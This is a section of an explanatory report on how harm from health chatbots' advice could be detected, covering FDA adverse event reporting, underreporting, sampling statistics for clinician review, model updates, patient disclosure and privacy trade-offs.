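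In poorer countries there may be no ambulance, and the best available person may be a community health worker. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing triage chatbots in such countries, simulated more than 5,000 turns of conversation with patients whose languages, habits and constraints resembled those of local users. The chatbots' instructions were revised between rounds to address the failures found. Developers would have to repeat this work for each place they serve, because an instruction that is safe in Nairobi may be useless in a village with no road to the hospital during the rains.

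## Whether harm can be detected when no clinician reports it

When a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home, the conversation usually ends there, so the transcript looks the same whether the person recovers, goes to hospital the next day or dies. To count the harm, someone has to learn what happened to them and connect it with the advice. In medicine, postmarket monitoring, which tracks how a product performs and whom it harms once it is in use, has always depended heavily on clinicians.

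### How harm from drugs and devices comes to light

In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, wrote a letter to *The Lancet* about babies born with severe malformations after their mothers had taken thalidomide for morning sickness. He had seen several such babies and knew what the mothers had taken, whereas each family knew of only one baby. Over the following years, governments set up reporting schemes to collect such observations from many doctors.

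FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main duties for medical devices in the US:

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
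| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Doctor's office, patient or carer | Nothing, but they may report voluntarily | FDA | None |

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2026) note in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* that manufacturers file 96.5% of the reports in the FDA's public database, health facilities about 0.5% and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. These shares probably understate clinicians' role, because a manufacturer must report an injury once it learns of one, and it often learns through a complaint from a doctor or hospital.

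Even when a professional is present, most harm goes unreported. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites research in which up to 94% of drug reactions never reached a reporting system. It also describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel off. Only 4% of the country's 674 episodes in six years were reported to the national monitoring programme.

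The FDA warns that its device reports cannot show how common an injury is, partly because many injuries go unreported and partly because nobody knows how often people use each device. A chatbot company knows almost exactly how many conversations people have had with its chatbot, but it has hardly any information about injuries.

### What happens when the user is alone

Suppose the man taking verapamil follows the chatbot's advice, adds Paxlovid and faints at home. If he recovers, probably nobody will know why he fainted. If he goes to hospital, a doctor may recognise the interaction and report the two drugs, but will include the chatbot only if the patient mentions it.

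One real case nearly went unexplained. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to tell them. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what ChatGPT had told him. Bromide poisoning is at least rare enough to make a doctor ask what caused it.

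Doctors have much less reason to ask about AI advice when a patient has delayed care, because people put off going to hospital long before chatbots existed. If a chatbot tells a woman that her chest pain is a pulled muscle and she arrives a day late with a heart attack, her chart will record when the pain began but probably not why she waited. She may not connect the delay with the chatbot, and if she dies at home, nobody can ask her.

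Even if OpenAI learns that ChatGPT's advice harmed someone, it may have no duty to report it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that every class of medical device is subject to adverse event reporting. But the FDA does not regulate ChatGPT as a device, so these rules would not require OpenAI to report a death that ChatGPT's advice contributed to. Congress has told the FDA to identify any new powers it needs to monitor AI after deployment, but that instruction also covers only devices.

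These losses multiply. Suppose chatbot advice injures 1,000 people and 600 of them later see a clinician. If a third of the 600 mention the chatbot, and clinicians report 6% of the cases they hear about, the regulator receives 12 reports. The 600 is invented, and the one-third and 6% rates come from research on complementary medicine and drug reactions, so the real number could be very different. Whatever the real number, a regulator that received 12 reports could not tell whether they stood for 1,000 injuries or 50.

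### What device status would add

Classing health chatbots as devices would create a duty to report, but reporting on existing AI devices has been poor. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 63% of them: a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which people use at home. None of the reports recorded where the event happened. About 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general.

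The DarioHealth reports give some idea of what to expect from people who use a health product alone. One user refused to troubleshoot the problem with the company, and another never answered its messages. The only two deaths in the dataset involved the DarioHealth monitor, and in both cases the family member who called did not blame it.

The reporting form suits AI badly. Reporters classify each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and they chose malfunction 91% of the time. As Babic and colleagues point out, a system that works well overall but poorly for one group of patients has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Researchers also have trouble finding the reports, because the standard device names include no codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

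The FDA's complaint rule for medical devices might work better for chatbots than for pacemakers. The FDA counts any written, electronic or oral statement that a device is unsafe or performs badly as a complaint, and the manufacturer must check whether each complaint describes a reportable event. If ChatGPT were a device, a user who wrote in the chat that its advice had put him in hospital would arguably have made a complaint. OpenAI would need software to find such messages but would not have to wait for him to fill in a form.

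### What developers can see, and what OpenAI has disclosed

Only the developer can look at every user's question and the answer given. It could use software to search for people who come back with worse symptoms or mention a hospital stay, but it cannot learn anything about those who never return. DeVerna and colleagues add that a company reporting on itself decides what counts as harm and has little reason to publicise bad cases.

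OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, covers people who connect their medical records or health apps to ChatGPT. It allows outside vendors to process these users' data for "safety monitoring", among other services. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may also improve its models using conversations that draw on connected records. The notice gives no error rate, injury count or number of conversations reviewed, though a privacy notice would not normally include these figures.

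OpenAI writes in *Health in ChatGPT* that physicians tested the service extensively before release and that it can still make mistakes. Hundreds of physician advisers in 60 countries write realistic scenarios and scoring rules for the company's models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI also used early users' feedback to refine the service. These methods can reveal bad answers, but not what happened to the people who received them.

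OpenAI can measure sensitive conversations when it chooses to. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It could probably produce a similar figure for users whom ChatGPT told to stay at home and who later mentioned going to hospital. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches Health In ChatGPT* reports that more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the separate health space, so the search would have to cover all of ChatGPT.

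### How much a sample can show

Clinicians could check a random sample of conversations or prescriptions for serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* cases without a serious error, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Cases reviewed, no serious error found | The true rate could still be about | Serious errors per 10,000 cases at that rate |
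|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

Utah's pilots change their level of review after a set number of patients or prescriptions, such as 100, 250 or 500. A clean record over 500 cases would be good evidence that an AI makes serious mistakes in fewer than one case in 50, but it would not rule out a rate of one in 200.

In the later stages, when doctors check only a sample, they will miss most errors. With a 10% random sample, the chance that *k* serious errors all escape review is 0.9ᵏ, so it takes 22 such errors before the doctors have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. It takes 45 with a 5% sample, or with a 10% sample if the doctors recognise only half of the errors they read.

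For a service as large as ChatGPT, the number of conversations reviewed matters much more than the percentage. If one health conversation in 10,000 contained a serious error, a random sample of a million would include about 100 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At five minutes per conversation, reading the sample would take about 46 clinicians a year. That is expensive, but OpenAI could afford it. Software could reduce the cost by picking out conversations about riskier subjects, such as drug doses and chest pain, as long as clinicians also read a random sample of everything else.

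A sample of this kind measures how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not how many people followed it or came to harm.

### Complaints, outside tests and medical records

Complaints come from people who know what happened after the AI gave its advice. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* describes a University of Oxford proposal to require feedback tools inside AI health products. But users rarely complain about an answer they believe, even if it is wrong. Asking users a week later whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found would probably reveal more than a button for rating the answer.

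State reporting has a similar gap. Doctronic sends Utah monthly reports, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes comments from the public. The lack of serious incidents in the first three months is mildly reassuring, but a patient whose drug was slowly damaging his kidneys would have had nothing to report by then. Nolla's 24-hour deadline for reporting severe injuries helps only if Nolla finds out about them. Companies without an agreement have none of these duties.

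Outside researchers can test the live product by opening ordinary accounts and asking the same questions at regular intervals. Ramaswamy's team found ChatGPT Health's erratic crisis banner by testing it this way. This method needs no private data and can reveal a sudden change after an update. But the researchers write the questions, and nobody acts on the answers. Etkin and Joralemon cite a study of chatbot answers about the 50 most prescribed drugs in the US, in which evaluators judged more than a fifth of a set of risky answers capable of causing severe harm or death if followed. The study could not show whether anyone had followed such an answer. DeVerna and colleagues note that AI companies give researchers no way to collect real conversations.

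Medical records are the best source on outcomes. The FDA already uses insurance claims to study drugs, but a claim shows only that a pharmacy dispensed verapamil, not that the patient asked a chatbot about it. For people who connect their records to ChatGPT, OpenAI may hold both the advice and the record of a later hospital admission. They are probably not typical users, and the records leave out anyone who never sought care. An admission after a conversation also doesn't prove that the advice caused it, since people ask about symptoms because they are already ill.

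### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks who should monitor generative AI devices after sale. Besides manufacturers, it mentions clinicians, health-care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies, according to Arnold & Porter. Hardly any of the others would see a conversation between a chatbot and someone at home, so the manufacturer would have to do most of the monitoring for consumer products. According to Hall Render, the FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do part of the monitoring, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

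Each model update weakens the evidence collected so far. Suppose clinicians review 250 conversations a month and the company updates its model every month. Even after years without finding a serious error, they could not rule out a serious error rate of 1.2% for the current version unless they assumed it behaves like the earlier ones. The FDA suggests that manufacturers could repeat their original tests after a change and compare the results. It also asks which changes a company could document in its quality records and which should need the agency's permission first.

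According to Covington, the FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could alert companies to updates when they rent their model from a supplier. In 2024 Innolitics proposed repeating a fixed test every night. Such a test with 1,000 cases would probably catch a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% (from about 10 errors to 30), but it would almost certainly miss a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

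A chatbot's performance can also get worse when nobody has changed it. Lenz points out that under the current quality rules a design change triggers new checks, so a gradual decline might not trigger any. For example, a chatbot trained before the FDA first authorised Paxlovid in December 2021 would have become less safe that month for people on verapamil, even without an update, because the two drugs can interact.

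Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

### The next clinician

A doctor who sees the patient later could ask what the chatbot said. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may come to require this. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, already expects clinicians to ask about everything a patient takes, including supplements. That should reveal a drug the patient started on a chatbot's advice, but it may miss one he is considering, one he has quietly stopped, or a diagnosis he has settled on. Etkin and Joralemon argue that as more patients use chatbots, a reasonably careful doctor would ask about these too, and a doctor who did not might fall below the standard of care.

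Patients seldom volunteer that they use AI. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, 29% had never had a patient disclose using it, although 30% believed that most patients do. Research on herbal remedies and similar treatments found that patients fail to tell their clinicians roughly two-thirds of the time, often because nobody asks. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medications because of it.

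Etkin and Joralemon are predicting how the law will develop, and they cite no court that has imposed this duty. Courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do, so as long as few doctors ask about chatbots, failing to ask is probably not negligent. Washington's highest court made an exception to this approach in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), holding eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Asking about chatbots is even easier than giving that test, but few courts have followed the decision.

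Asking patients about AI advice is worthwhile whatever the courts decide, because it takes seconds and could catch a mistake before it does damage. But it would miss the many people who never see a provider after getting an AI answer. A doctor who discovers bad advice can correct it for that patient and write it in the chart, but no one is obliged to collect such notes from different hospitals and compare them.

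### The privacy cost

People ask chatbots about abortions, addictions and affairs partly because no one they know is listening. More than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (Axios, 2026). If users thought strangers were reading, some would leave out the embarrassing detail that mattered most, and others would stop asking.

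They also have less legal protection than patients do. HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a chatbot company that someone consults on her own. DeVerna and colleagues warn that health data from chatbots could leak, or reach advertisers and insurers. OpenAI states in its notice that it does not sell users' personal data or use synced health records to target advertisements. It may still disclose data when legally required, so a conversation kept for safety research could be used in a divorce or criminal case.

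How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on its purpose. To estimate how often ChatGPT gives dangerous health advice, clinicians could read a million conversations a year with names removed. If each of its 300 million weekly health users had one health conversation a week, the sample would include fewer than one in 15,000 of them. To help each person who receives dangerous advice, software would have to scan everyone's conversations and someone would have to contact the users it flagged. The small sample is much easier to justify, provided that the reviewers cannot identify users and the company deletes the copies afterwards. Removing names is not always enough, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify someone.

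OpenAI lets users delete conversations at any time, which protects their privacy but may also destroy the only evidence of what went wrong. Users can instead export their data, and DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a right to access their own health conversations, so that an injured patient can show them to a doctor. This poses little risk to privacy because the patient decides who sees the conversations.

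### A duty to report, and a study

Lawmakers could require any company whose AI answers large numbers of health questions to report suspected deaths and serious injuries within 30 days, whether or not its product is a medical device. On its own, this duty would reward companies for not looking for harm, since they can't report what they don't know about. The law would also have to require them to search conversations for signs of injury, and to publish how many health conversations took place and how many they checked. The reports would not prove fault. The FDA already states that a device report is not in itself evidence that the device caused the injury.

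Reports could reveal a pattern, such as several patients with the same drug interaction, but they would not show how common harm is. To estimate that, independent clinicians would need access to a random sample of real conversations. ChatGPT conversations would be the most useful, because 84% of consumers who use AI for health information use ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. A right of access may not be enough to obtain these conversations. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers data, but DeVerna and colleagues report that platforms have fallen well short of complying.

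Researchers would also have to start from the patients. Hospital staff could ask everyone admitted with a heart attack or stroke whether they had consulted a chatbot about the symptoms, and request permission to copy the conversation. Researchers would then compare patients who arrived late with those who came promptly. If 18% of the late group and 10% of the prompt group had used a chatbot, about 300 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The study would also count people whom a chatbot had sent to hospital in time, which no reporting system does. It would miss those who died at home, unless relatives could supply the conversations. Higher chatbot use among late arrivals would not prove that chatbots cause delay, because people reluctant to see a doctor may be more likely to ask a chatbot first. Some transcripts would help by showing whether the patient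 was already planning to go to hospital before the chatbot answered.
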